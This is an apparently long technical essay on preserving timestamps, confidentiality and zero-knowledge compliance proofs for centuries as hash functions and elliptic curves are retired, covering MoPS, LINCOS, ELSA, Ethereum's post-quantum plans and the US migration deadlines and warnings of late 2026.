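Researchers found weaknesses in MD5 and SHA-1 several years before they produced full collisions. Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's main component in 1996, eight years before Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found one for the whole function. In 2005 Wang's team showed that a SHA-1 collision would take far fewer than the expected 2⁸⁰ steps, and in 2017 Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced one after about 2⁶³ steps. A sample entry in Gondrom and colleagues' standard lists SHA-1 as valid until 2010, so an archive that followed it would have renewed its SHA-1 evidence seven years before that collision. These cases are too few to predict how long the next function will last, especially if AI speeds up the search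 for attacks.

A collision does not by itself let anyone alter an honest old record, because the attacker has to choose both inputs. Replacing an existing document requires a second preimage, which is a different input with the same hash as that document. This is much harder to find, as a comparison with birthdays illustrates. In a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, but you would need to meet 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours.

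A random search takes about 2⁶⁴ steps to find an MD5 collision (two files with the same hash), but about 2¹²⁸ to find a second preimage (a different file with the same hash as a given one). A laptop can now find MD5 collisions in seconds. In 2009 Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki reduced the work of finding an input for a given MD5 hash to about 2¹²³ steps, but a machine making a billion billion attempts a second would still need about 340 billion years. The collisions found in 2004 therefore did not make it feasible to alter an honest file timestamped with MD5 in 1995 without changing its hash.

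The danger comes from dishonest authors, who can prepare a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash, have the harmless one timestamped and present the harmful one later. Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack in 2008, using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare two certificates with the same MD5 hash. A commercial certificate authority signed the harmless one, for an ordinary website. The researchers then copied the signature onto the other, which would have let them vouch for any website. They could not have done this with a certificate that somebody else had already written.

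In a compliance archive, the operator writes the files and has the most to gain from preparing two files with the same hash. The regulator should therefore stop accepting new files under a hash function at the first serious sign that finding collisions is feasible. It has more time to rehash files it already holds, as long as they arrived before anyone could find collisions.

### A century of renewals in MoPS

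A group around the cryptographer Johannes Buchmann at the Technical University of Darmstadt has built several storage systems meant to last a century or more. In *MoPS*, Weinert, Demirel and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 years of renewals, with new timestamps every two years and two changes of hash function. For a single one-megabyte document, all the renewals took 33 seconds of computing. The evidence grew to 680 kilobytes, and checking it took 1.3 seconds.

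In another MoPS design, a notary checks the old evidence, signs the document with its original date and discards everything else. The evidence then takes up only 9 kilobytes after a century, a saving of 671 kilobytes. But one dishonest notary at any point could have invented the date, and nobody could check afterwards, so the saving is a poor reason for a regulator to accept this design.

MoPS's schedule also shows that renewals can happen on every planned date and still fail. Its signatures use RSA throughout, with longer keys in 2038 and 2084. Shor's algorithm breaks both RSA and elliptic curves, and longer keys would delay this only a little. The RSA schemes might then all fail within a few years of each other, and a forger could invent the whole chain. The new scheme needs to rest on a different assumption from the old one.

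### Keeping the contents secret

MoPS protects the dates of records but not their confidentiality. An archive can renew the proof of a date, but *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality* (Geihs, 2018) explains that nobody can make an attacker forget leaked information. In TU Darmstadt's *Keeping health data under lock and key*, Buchmann predicts that within 20 years attackers will be able to read all data encrypted today. This is pessimistic for the strongest current ciphers, but a hospital that must keep records private for a century has reason to plan for it.

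*LINCOS* (Braun, Buchmann and colleagues, 2017) presented the first storage system that protects both the dates and the contents of documents indefinitely. Ordinary timestamping can leak information because the service can test guesses about a document against its hash. LINCOS instead sends the service a commitment that hides the document even from someone with unlimited computing power.

It uses a Pedersen commitment, written mG + rH in the curve notation used earlier. Here m is the message (in practice a hash of the document), r is a random number, and G and H are public points. Suppose we work modulo 101 and H = 38G. The commitment to m = 7 with r = 20 is then 60G, because 7 + 38 × 20 leaves a remainder of 60. But m = 50 with r = 80 also gives 60G. Every other message also gives 60G for some value of r, so the commitment reveals nothing about m.

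The same example shows why the owner must renew commitments. Anyone who learns the number 38 can calculate that r = 80 and claim to have committed to 50. A quantum computer could find that number. Before this becomes possible, the owner makes a new commitment, under another scheme, to the document and all the earlier random numbers. Like hash-tree renewal, this requires the document itself. A separate evidence service can renew timestamps without seeing any secrets, because timestamp renewal doesn't require the document.

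LINCOS stores the documents by secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979. Suppose the owner wants any three of four institutions to be able to recover the number 42, but no two of them. The owner picks two random numbers, here 17 and 9, and gives the institutions the values of

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 9x² (modulo 101)

at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 68, 11, 73 and 52. Any three values determine f. From the first three, the secret is 3 × 68 − 3 × 11 + 73 = 244, or 42 modulo 101. Two values reveal nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one polynomial of this form that passes through both.

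A patient thief might steal one share every few years, so the institutions also refresh their shares. They can add the values of a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, such as 5x + 7x². The shares become 80, 49, 50 and 83, and the secret is still 42. A thief who stole 68 from the first institution before the change, and 49 and 50 from the next two after it, would calculate 3 × 68 − 3 × 49 + 50, which is 6 modulo 101 rather than 42.

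Secret sharing relies on the institutions that hold the shares instead of on a mathematical assumption. Three of the four could collude to read everything, and if two lost their shares between refreshes, the document could not be recovered. The regulator could reduce both risks by choosing institutions in different countries and using more than four.

The shares also have to be protected in transit. Braun and colleagues encrypted them with one-time pads, random keys as long as the data, which they distributed over an experimental quantum network in Tokyo. The network produced about 40 kilobits of key a second, so generating enough key to send one gigabyte took 2.3 days. At that speed, LINCOS could protect 158 gigabytes if it renewed the shares every two years. Braun and colleagues expected the rate to reach 1 megabit a second soon, which would raise the limit to about 4 terabytes, or the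 genomes of 5,000 people. Without such a network, an eavesdropper could record the shares in transit and try to decrypt them decades later.

### The medical-records test

LINCOS needs a separate commitment and timestamp for each document. *ELSA* (Geihs and Buchmann, 2018) reduces this to one of each for a whole batch by putting the commitments into a Merkle tree. The owner can later reveal one document without revealing anything about the others.

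The comparison of the two systems uses a scenario based on a medium-sized doctor's office. Over 100 years, the office adds ten records of 10 kilobytes every month, for a total of 12,000. Each year somebody retrieves and checks one record from every previous year. The systems renew signatures every two years, the typical lifetime of a certificate, and shares every five. Commitments last ten years because they involve no secret key to steal. After 2030, the signatures change from RSA to XMSS, a hash-based scheme.

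| Measurement | LINCOS | ELSA |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for the whole century | 6.8 hours | 24 minutes |
| One timestamp renewal in 2116 | 21.9 minutes | 0.34 seconds |
| Storage at the evidence service after 100 years | 1.75 GB | 17 MB |
| Storage at each of four institutions | 559 MB | 748 MB |

The original records take up only 120 megabytes, and ELSA's four institutions together store about 25 times that much. This multiplier adds a lot of storage for large witnesses but almost none for small records.

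An institution may still learn something from seeing which files the owner opens. For instance, if the regulator suddenly retrieves every record from one week, an employee there could warn the operator. *PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2018) hides which files are opened by having the owner retrieve, re-encode and move several blocks of data at every access, in a pattern that looks random to the institutions.

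This privacy takes substantial storage and time. Geihs and colleagues estimate that after a century the evidence service stores about 50 kilobytes for each block, roughly 35 times ELSA's figure per record. They also calculate that renewing the protection of 65,536 documents takes more than four hours, based on the number of operations and excluding network delays.

The ELSA test ran on one computer in a single session, so it shows that the calculations are practical but not that an institution would keep doing them. Renewing every two years for 300 years takes 150 renewals. If staff have a 0.5 percent chance of missing each one, they will probably miss at least one. A missed renewal does no damage if the current scheme lasts until somebody notices, so the archive should switch schemes many years before it expects the old one to fail.

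### What the security proofs assume

For about 25 years, nobody proved in detail that renewal works. Geihs's thesis gave the first formal proofs for several schemes based on it. His model includes an attacker who keeps computing for centuries, gets faster over time and may switch to a quantum computer.

The results limit the chance of a forged date to the sum of the chances that individual schemes fail while in use. For example, if an archive uses 50 signature keys and 10 commitment schemes in a century, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing while in use, the chance of a forged date is at most about 60 in a billion. The exact theorem for ELSA also requires each scheme to withstand an attacker with considerably more computing power than the real one. Still, the risk grows only in proportion to the number of schemes, so a long chain is not much weaker than a short one.

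The proofs depend on a stronger property of hash functions than collision resistance. A timestamp shows that a hash existed on a certain date, and people infer that the document existed too. That inference fails if somebody can publish a hash first and write a matching document afterwards. In 2006 John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno described how a forger who can find many collisions could do this and appear to have predicted the future. Geihs therefore assumes that anyone who publishes a hash already knows an input for it. For ELSA's commitments, this assumption follows from treating the hash function as perfectly random, an idealisation also used in most arguments for the Fiat-Shamir step.

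Two other assumptions are harder to accept for an archive. ELSA's theorem assumes that each scheme has a fixed failure date and that the attacker gets its secret keys only after that date, so it does not cover an unreported key theft before then. It also assumes that the timestamping service always signs the correct time.

### A failure that nobody announces

The condition on dates depends on when a scheme actually fails, which may be long before the public hears of it. A summary of the method published by DIMACS, a mathematics and computing centre at Rutgers University, describes a system compromised "at a definite later date", but a real archive may never learn that date.

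One powerful method of attacking ciphers stayed secret for more than a decade. By 1974, the IBM designers of the cipher DES knew about differential cryptanalysis, and they kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method only around 1990.

Suppose an archive adopts a signature scheme in 2050 and replaces it on schedule in 2060. Forgers secretly break the scheme in 2054, and the public finds out in 2070. The archive appears to have renewed its evidence ten years before the break, but between 2054 and 2060 the forgers could have backdated documents to 2050 and had them renewed along with the genuine ones.

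Frequent renewal protects against a broken signature scheme only if it changes the scheme. In ELSA's schedule, the office gets a new signature key every two years, which limits the damage from a stolen key, but it uses the same version of XMSS from 2031 to 2090. If someone found an attack on that version in 2040 and kept it secret, it could remain useful for 50 years.

Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two evidence records for each document, each using a different hash function, signature scheme and timestamping service. If each record has an independent 5 percent chance of failing undetected in any one renewal period, the chance that both fail in the same period is 0.25 percent.

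However, a patient forger might not need both failures at once. If the archive renews the two records separately, the forger could fabricate one during a failure in 2060 and the other during a failure in 2090. The archive can prevent this by having every renewal cover the document and both records together. A record fabricated in 2090 would then be missing from the renewals made in the 2060s.

### Keeping trustworthy time

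Renewal cannot correct a date that was false from the start. A bribed timestamping service can sign any date even when its key is secure and its cryptography is unbroken, and every later renewal will preserve the false date.

One of Haber and Stornetta's original solutions was to have several other users of the service sign each request as witnesses. A random number generator seeded with the document's hash picks the witnesses, so clients cannot directly choose accomplices. But a client can keep making trivial changes to the document until the generator picks only dishonest witnesses. If a tenth of users are dishonest and each document needs ten witnesses, this takes about ten billion attempts, which a graphics card can make in seconds. With 40 witnesses, it would take about 10⁴⁰ attempts.

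Bayer and colleagues proposed publishing roots where many people would see and keep them. Local groups would combine their hashes into a tree, regions would combine the local roots, and a single worldwide value would appear each day in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. From 1995, Surety, a company based on Haber and Stornetta's work, printed a hash in the *New York Times* every week.

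To backdate a document, a forger would have to replace the printed value in libraries around the world or find a document that fits a root already in print. Bribing a timestamping service or secretly breaking a signature scheme would not help, because the date does not depend on a signature. The archive also does not have to renew timestamps every two years. It only has to rehash its documents when the hash function ages, which happened twice in MoPS's 100-year simulation.

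Published roots can also show that a file was not completed before its stated date. If the regulator requires each day's file to include the previous day's published root, which nobody could have predicted, the operator can't have finished the file before that root appeared. The next root to include the file shows that it existed by then. Together, the two roots date the file to within about a day.

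Weinert and colleagues note that this method still relies on witnesses who can confirm when a value appeared, and on nobody being able to change or delete it. They left it out of their software because they knew of no free service that offered it. One had appeared in 2016, when the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced OpenTimestamps, which puts Merkle roots into the Bitcoin blockchain. The block headers needed to check these dates grow by about 4 megabytes a year, so an archive could easily store three centuries of them.

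Bitcoin may not last that long. If it stopped, future computers might be fast enough to produce a false history with different roots, and identifying the real one would require old copies of the headers held by independent parties. The regulator should therefore also print its daily roots in official gazettes and deposit them with libraries in several countries. Printing two roots from unrelated hash functions would take 128 characters a day, and a forger would have to find one document that matches both.

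## How Ethereum and the US government decide to retire an assumption

Ethereum and the US government are both retiring elliptic curves. Ethereum's developers can only propose the change and hope that thousands of independent operators install it, while the government sets deadlines by order. On 2 December 2026 US officials urged everyone to move faster, citing discoveries they would not describe.

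### Where Ethereum uses elliptic curves

| Use | Current scheme | Planned replacement | Who has to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on new blocks | BLS signatures on BLS12-381 | Hash-based signatures | All validators together |
| Commitments to posted data | KZG on BLS12-381 | Merkle roots and hash-based proofs | The whole network together |
| Rollup proofs | Often Groth16 or Plonk on BN254 | STARKs without a wrapper | Each rollup separately |
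| Payments | Signatures on secp256k1 | Post-quantum signatures | Each account's owner |

Validators are participants who lock up ether in return for a vote on which blocks are genuine. Rollups are systems that process transactions outside Ethereum and post the results to it, often with a proof.

The votes are the hardest to replace, because BLS signatures on the same block can be added together, and hash functions have no equivalent property. A validator with secret key s publishes sG. To sign a block, the validator hashes it to a curve point M and publishes sM, and anyone can check with a pairing that e(G, sM) = e(sG, M). Suppose two validators have the keys 17 and 9, and M hides the number 40. Modulo 101, their signatures hide 74 and 57, which add up to 30. The sum of their keys, 26, times 40 also gives 30. One 96-byte signature can therefore stand for thousands of votes.

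To sign one bit with a hash-based signature, the signer publishes the hashes of two secret random strings in advance, then reveals the first string for 0 or the second for 1. Each pair is safe to use only once, so schemes such as XMSS put many one-time keys under one Merkle root. The signatures are roughly 3 kilobytes each and can't be added together into one signature. If 30,000 validators voted every 12 seconds, the network would have to carry about 90 megabytes of signatures each time. The plan is to use leanVM, the small zkVM described earlier, to replace all those signatures with one proof that they are valid.

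Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation had been aiming to finish the core changes by 2029. In November 2026 the outlet 品傳媒 reported that they had brought the target forward to the end of 2028.

### Changing rules that nobody can impose

Anyone can publish a proposal to change Ethereum. Several teams write separate versions of the software that runs the network, and their developers discuss proposals on public calls until no serious objection remains. The teams then add the change to their programs, try it on test networks and release versions that switch to the new rules at a set time. Each operator decides whether to install the new release. If validators holding more than a third of the locked ether refused, the upgraded network could not finalise blocks.

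The Ethereum Foundation pays for much of the research but cannot make anyone adopt the results. Its 128-bit security target for zkVMs has influence only because other developers respect it. When the Foundation grew worried about Tornado Cash, it could only urge people to withdraw their money, because nobody can switch off the application's contracts.

People who reject a change to Ethereum can keep the old rules. In 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. The rules had allowed this, but most of the community adopted an upgrade that moved the money back. A minority refused, and their version of the ledger, without the reversal, still exists as Ethereum Classic.

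This openness works badly when the reason for a change must stay secret. Zcash's developers disabled Orchard before explaining why, and Ethereum would probably also need a small group to act before the reason could be made public.

### What happens to the old blocks

Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so the newest block fixes the entire history. Suppose the network adopts hash-based signatures in 2028 and somebody breaks BLS12-381 in 2035. That person could compute the 2026 validators' secret keys and sign a false version of that year's blocks. But every genuine block since 2028 depends on the hash of the real version. As long as the network switches before the break, each new block in effect renews the timestamp on all earlier ones.

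This protects someone who already knows a recent genuine block. A newcomer could still be fooled, because a forger can extend the false 2026 history to 2028 and appoint made-up validators with valid hash-based keys. Ethereum already faces a similar attack, since former validators could sell their old keys. New participants therefore start from a recent block hash supplied by a source they trust. After a century, trust in the old blocks would depend on the hash function and on people having kept track of the right chain.

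Retired schemes also weaken the records inside older blocks. The network checks a rollup's proof only once, when it arrives, so a forged Groth16 proof from 2027 would remain part of the history, along with every payment that relied on it. Most participants delete the large batches of rollup data after about 18 days and keep only the KZG commitments. Somebody who learns τ can find other data that fits the same commitments. In the earlier example, where τ = 38, the polynomials X² + 3 and X² + X − 35 have the same commitment. Anyone who will need to prove what a batch contained should keep the data and record its Merkle root before τ becomes known.

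### The American deadlines

NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October 2026. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, which means people may still use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The 2024 draft deprecated only the weakest key sizes in 2030. The final version covers all approved sizes, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

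Sensitive systems have to move earlier. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives the dates in Executive Order 14412, which President Trump issued in June 2026. The NSA, which protects classified systems, has its own list of approved algorithms, called CNSA 2.0.

| Deadline | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must support CNSA 2.0 | National security |
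| 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment | Federal high-value and high-impact |
| 31 December 2030 | Remove equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 | National security |
| 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | Federal high-value and high-impact |
| 31 December 2031 | Use CNSA 2.0 algorithms | National security |
| End of 2035 | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves | All that follow NIST's standards |

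The NSA allows some exceptions to its dates. Some companies set earlier deadlines than the government's. Coker reports that by October, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Google were all aiming to finish in 2029.

Agencies often miss such deadlines. NIST says earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). An October audit cited by EconoTimes found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices reviewed. Hurst (2026) writes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the government ordered agencies to sign their internet domain records by December 2009. Nearly 17 years later, NIST still finds federal domains without signatures.

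The advice can also change before people have followed it. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts how the NSA urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later, the NSA advised those who had not yet moved to skip that migration and save their money for quantum-resistant algorithms.

These schedules omit a distinction that matters for an archive, between ending new signatures under an old scheme and refusing to check existing ones. NIST's earlier guidance has a category called "legacy use", which lets people keep verifying signatures made while the algorithm was approved. A regulator needs the same category for proofs, but it should apply only to files with independent evidence of their dates, to keep out backdated forgeries.

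### The warnings of 2 and 3 December 2026

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's press release, which cites "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". AI companies had disclosed these discoveries to the government. The NSA did not say which cryptographic systems were affected.

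The same day, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) gave the public a milder message. In their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, they assessed that the AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued a joint statement supporting a faster move.

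On 3 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejected the common assumption that the warning was about Anthropic's published lattice results. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from that work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say which algorithms it affected or whether it involved quantum computers.

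NIST issued its own statement that evening, calling on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections, again without naming an algorithm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that NIST promised a faster deprecation timetable only five weeks after publishing the previous one.

### Guessing which algorithms are affected

In its technical advisory, the NSA tells operators to check their systems for algorithms outside its approved lists. It gives as examples pairing-based cryptography, which includes Groth16 and KZG, and most elliptic curves smaller than 384 bits. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He suspects that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies did not mention any advance in quantum hardware. He also points out that BLS12-381, despite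 its name, has a 255-bit group size, so a general attack on 256-bit curves would probably work on it too.

Hurst finds the list less revealing, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same larger curves and RSA keys. Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not imply that it is insecure. This objection seems right about the list, since the NSA would probably have named pairings as unapproved whether or not anyone had found an attack on them.

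Other hints point towards Valsorda's reading but are second-hand. Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken, though cryptographers may call a scheme broken when an attack is merely faster than it should be. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told people after a briefing to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap, so either Prince was being cautious or he and the NSA were giving different advice.

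### Acting on a break that the public cannot inspect

Publishing the attack would help attackers before most people could defend themselves, but waiting for publication could mean waiting too long. SMBlog notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. If a migration takes 10 years, a 75-year secret encrypted with the old scheme in the last year needs that scheme to stay secure until 85 years after the migration began. A regulator that stores encrypted witnesses has the same problem, and it can't schedule proof renewals around a date it doesn't know.

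The joint statement's reassurance is also weaker for a shared setup than for ordinary websites. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical, so only a few organisations could afford it. Suppose it reduced the security of a curve to 80 bits. The machine from the first section would then need two weeks for each key. An attacker could not break millions of websites at that rate, but two weeks spent on τ would let them forge proofs in every system that relied on that setup, which could ruin an entire archive even if the attack never became widespread.

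Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, is among those urging calm. According to Soghoian, he called the move a strategic priority, not an emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Even the NCSC, which considers the discovery valid, recommended a measured approach for most users, and Hurst writes that its target for the most important work remained 1 January 2031. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, causing outages and expense that careful planning would avoid.

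How much to trust the warning depends partly on how many people independently checked the discovery. The warning has many supporters, but the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner, and some of the eight companies may have made the discovery themselves. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the discovery was entirely made up, but it is much weaker evidence of how bad the break is.

The NSA's record gives reasons both to follow its unexplained advice and to distrust it. In the 1970s it helped strengthen DES against an attack it was keeping secret, but it also pressed IBM to shorten the cipher's key. In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator the NSA had promoted. It used two public points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knew the logarithm relating them could predict the generator's output. That logarithm was a trapdoor like τ, but there had been no ceremony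 to keep anyone from knowing it. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted the trapdoor.

The December advice is easier to trust because it sends people to public standards that thousands of outside experts have examined. Valsorda also points out that the NSA dropped its usual objection to hybrids, which combine an old algorithm with a new one. An agency trying to steer people towards a weak new algorithm would have little reason to let them keep a second one beside it. A regulator could reasonably act on such a warning if the action would do no harm should the warning turn out to be wrong. Regulators could therefore have fresh timestamps added to old proofs, but should not have the proofs thrown away.

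### The costs of being able to switch

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. An organisation needs an inventory of where it uses each algorithm, software that can accept a new one, and practice in making the change. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advisory treats crypto-agility as equal in importance to the strength of the algorithms. Hurst suggests asking suppliers, before buying a device, how it could change the algorithm that checks its own software. The buyer can then choose another product if the change would mean replacing the circuit board.

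The mechanism for switching algorithms can itself be attacked. Systems that support several algorithms have to agree on which to use, and an attacker may be able to push them towards the weakest. In 2015 researchers published an attack called Logjam, which made web connections fall back to 512-bit keys, an option left over from the 1990s, when US export rules required weak encryption. About 8 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable, although almost nobody still needed the option.

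An archive has a similar weakness if each file states which proof system it uses and the checking software relies on that label. A forger would label a new file with the oldest broken system. The software should therefore use the file's independently established date to choose its rules, and reject any system that the regulator had not approved on that date. Adding a better system does not help while the software still accepts the old one for new files. Hurst makes the same point about certificates, where an attacker who can forge under an old root can deceive every device that still trusts it, even if the device also trusts a new one.

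Switching to new cryptography too quickly can weaken security. SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, had reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, using a program that ran in about an hour on a single processor core. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but always in combination with an elliptic curve, so the break did not expose those connections to ordinary computers. Someone who had replaced the curve with SIKE alone would have lost decades of security against them.

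Hybrids protect against that mistake, but they need more code and more testing. EconoTimes reports that NIST has warned they can add complexity, security risks and costs. New code for proofs is particularly risky, as the missing equation in Orchard and the badly chosen parameters in LaBRADOR showed. An operator that replaced its circuits in a fortnight because an assumption might fail could easily end up with a broken program.

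### Who may declare an assumption dead

Over 300 years, somebody will have to make this declaration many times, and whoever makes it may have a conflict of interest. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. Nobody without access to classified information can tell. The US government has a process for weighing such secrets against public safety, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If an agency with such a conflict delayed its declaration, the regulator might accept forged proofs for years.

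A false declaration could destroy honest evidence instead. Suppose officials in 2090 want to punish an operator whose daily proofs show that it obeyed the rule throughout the 2070s. They announce that the proof system failed in 2070 and that the details are classified. The operator's timestamps don't protect it, because a forger could have made a false proof on any day after the supposed failure. The announcement discredits about 7,300 proofs. If the officials had named 2085, they would have discredited only about 1,800 and left the proofs from the 2070s intact, so the power to choose the date matters more than the power to announce a failure.

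Operators might also abuse a declaration. If the data behind a filed commitment later became embarrassing, the operator would benefit from an official finding that anyone could have opened the commitment to different data.

A national agency such as NIST has the expertise to make these decisions, but Dual_EC_DRBG shows that an intelligence service can influence such an agency, and the agency may not exist in 300 years. Ethereum's method makes it harder for one institution to take control, because people who disagree can keep their own version. But for a regulator, a permanent split could leave two courts disagreeing about which proofs count. The DAO upgrade also shows that a community without a central authority can override a result it dislikes.

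With public challenges, some of these decisions would not depend on anyone's judgment. The regulator could hash a public phrase to a point H on the curve, so that nobody knows the number k for which H = kG. Anyone who later publishes k has proved that they can break the curve. Checking the answer takes a fraction of a second, and k does not reveal how they found it. Similar challenges on smaller curves could give an early warning. If the discovery did concern elliptic curves, an AI company could have used one of these in December 2026 to show roughly how strong its attack was.

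But an unsolved challenge would be weak evidence that nobody has found an attack. Someone with a secret attack might earn more by forging proofs than by claiming a prize, and the prize at FoomCash went unclaimed for eight months even though the flaw was publicly visible. A solution would show only that the break had happened by a certain date, not when it first became possible.

The regulator could limit abuse by requiring stronger evidence for decisions that do more damage. A single agency could act on a secret warning to stop new filings under a suspect scheme or order fresh timestamps. Voiding old proofs should require public evidence of the break and its date, and the affected operator should be able to challenge that evidence in court. Before the court decides, the operator should be allowed to re-prove its statements from the stored witnesses. If it cannot, the archive should still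 keep the old proofs and mark them as unsupported, so that a later court can restore them if the announcement of the break turns out to be false.

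## Moving three centuries of compliance proofs to new assumptions: a worked example

A regulator that stops relying on a cryptographic assumption still has to decide what to do with the proofs it already holds. The closest published plan is Kao's 2025 proposal for the audit logs of regulated AI systems. It protects signed records, but zero-knowledge proofs can fail in ways that signatures cannot.

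### Kao's plan for signed records

Kao starts with a company that logs every run of a medical or financial AI system in a fixed-length record. Each record contains eight 32-byte hashes, which identify the job, model, code, input, output, policy, hardware environment and previous record. The company's platform signs the hashes with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, and the signature brings the record to 320 bytes.

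A quantum computer could forge that signature. Kao therefore defines three things that an attacker with such a computer should still be unable to do:

- **Q-Audit Integrity:** make a valid record of an event that the system never logged.
- **Q-Non-Equivocation:** show two auditors different valid logs with the same summary hash. (The system hashes each new record together with the previous summary, so the latest value depends on the whole log.)
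- **Q-Binding:** make one record count for two different events.

Kao proves that a log signed with a post-quantum scheme has all three properties. The chance of violating Q-Audit Integrity is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding a hash collision. The other two properties depend only on the hash function. For old logs, this means that someone who breaks Ed25519 can invent new records but can't alter the ones behind a summary hash that an auditor already holds.

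Kao offers three ways to migrate. With hybrid signatures, the platform signs each new record under both the old scheme and a post-quantum one, and an auditor checks both. With re-signing, a trusted service hashes each old record and signs the hash with a post-quantum key. With Merkle-root anchoring, the service puts a batch of old records into a Merkle tree and signs only the root.

| Scheme | Signature size | Signatures per second on one core | Record size |
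|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 35,000 | 320 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 (lattice-based) | 3,309 bytes | 5,000 | 3.6 KB |
| SLH-DSA-128s (hash-based) | 7,856 bytes | 5 | 8.1 KB |

At these speeds, re-signing 10 million records with ML-DSA-65 takes about 34 minutes on one core. Anchoring 100 million records in batches of 4,096 requires 24,415 signatures, which take under five seconds, plus the time to hash the records. Kao measured the existing Ed25519 system but took the post-quantum speeds from published benchmarks, so the migration times are estimates.

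The plan leaves out most of what a compliance archive needs. A valid record shows that the holder of a key vouched for eight hashes. If the operator's own platform signs a false record, that record is genuine under all three definitions. None of the definitions corresponds to soundness, and the records have no witness to keep or hide. Kao leaves confidentiality to future work. The plan covers only one change of scheme in a log kept for 10 to 30 years, whereas the regulator may need a dozen. Both methods for old records work only if the log is intact on the day the service signs it.

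### A billion proofs and one root a day

Suppose the regulator oversees 10,000 operators instead of one from 2026 to 2326, and each sends it one proof a day. It would receive about 3.65 million proofs a year, or 1.1 billion in all.

| Stored item | Size of each | Total after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 proofs on BLS12-381 | 192 bytes | 210 GB |
| Hash-based proofs | 300 KB | 329 TB |
| Hash of each proof | 32 bytes | 35 GB |
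| Daily Merkle roots | 32 bytes | 3.5 MB |

A Groth16 proof is 192 bytes here instead of 128 because points on BLS12-381 are longer than points on BN254. The figure for hash-based proofs is roughly the limit that Kadianakis set for Ethereum's proofs by the end of 2026. Even the larger archive would fit on eleven 30-terabyte disks.

Each day's 10,000 proofs go into one Merkle tree. The tree needs 14 levels, which hold up to 16,384 proofs (13 would hold only 8,192), so linking one proof to the day's root takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. That is more than twice the length of the Groth16 proof, but the archive doesn't have to store these paths because it can rebuild them from the stored hashes. To check a filing from 3 March 2029, a court in 2326 hashes the file, combines the result in order with the 14 hashes in its path, and compares the answer with the root published on the day of the filing.

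### Five routes against two forgers

Suppose the operators file Groth16 proofs and somebody breaks the curve in 2050. One forger acts in 2040, while the curve is still secure, and exploits an error in the circuit. Another acts in 2060, when the broken curve makes it possible to forge an accepted proof of any statement, and wants to backdate it to 2040.

| Route | Forger in 2040 with a circuit error | Forger in 2060 with a broken curve |
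|---|---|---|
| Date and seal the old proofs | Succeeds | Fails if the archive sealed the 2040 filings before 2050 |
| Re-prove from stored witnesses | Fails if the new circuit is correct | Fails if the archive dated the commitment to the data in 2040 |
| Prove in a new system that the old proof verified | Succeeds | Succeeds unless the old proof has a date before 2050 |
| Require two proofs from the start | Succeeds if both proofs share the error | Fails while the second assumption holds |
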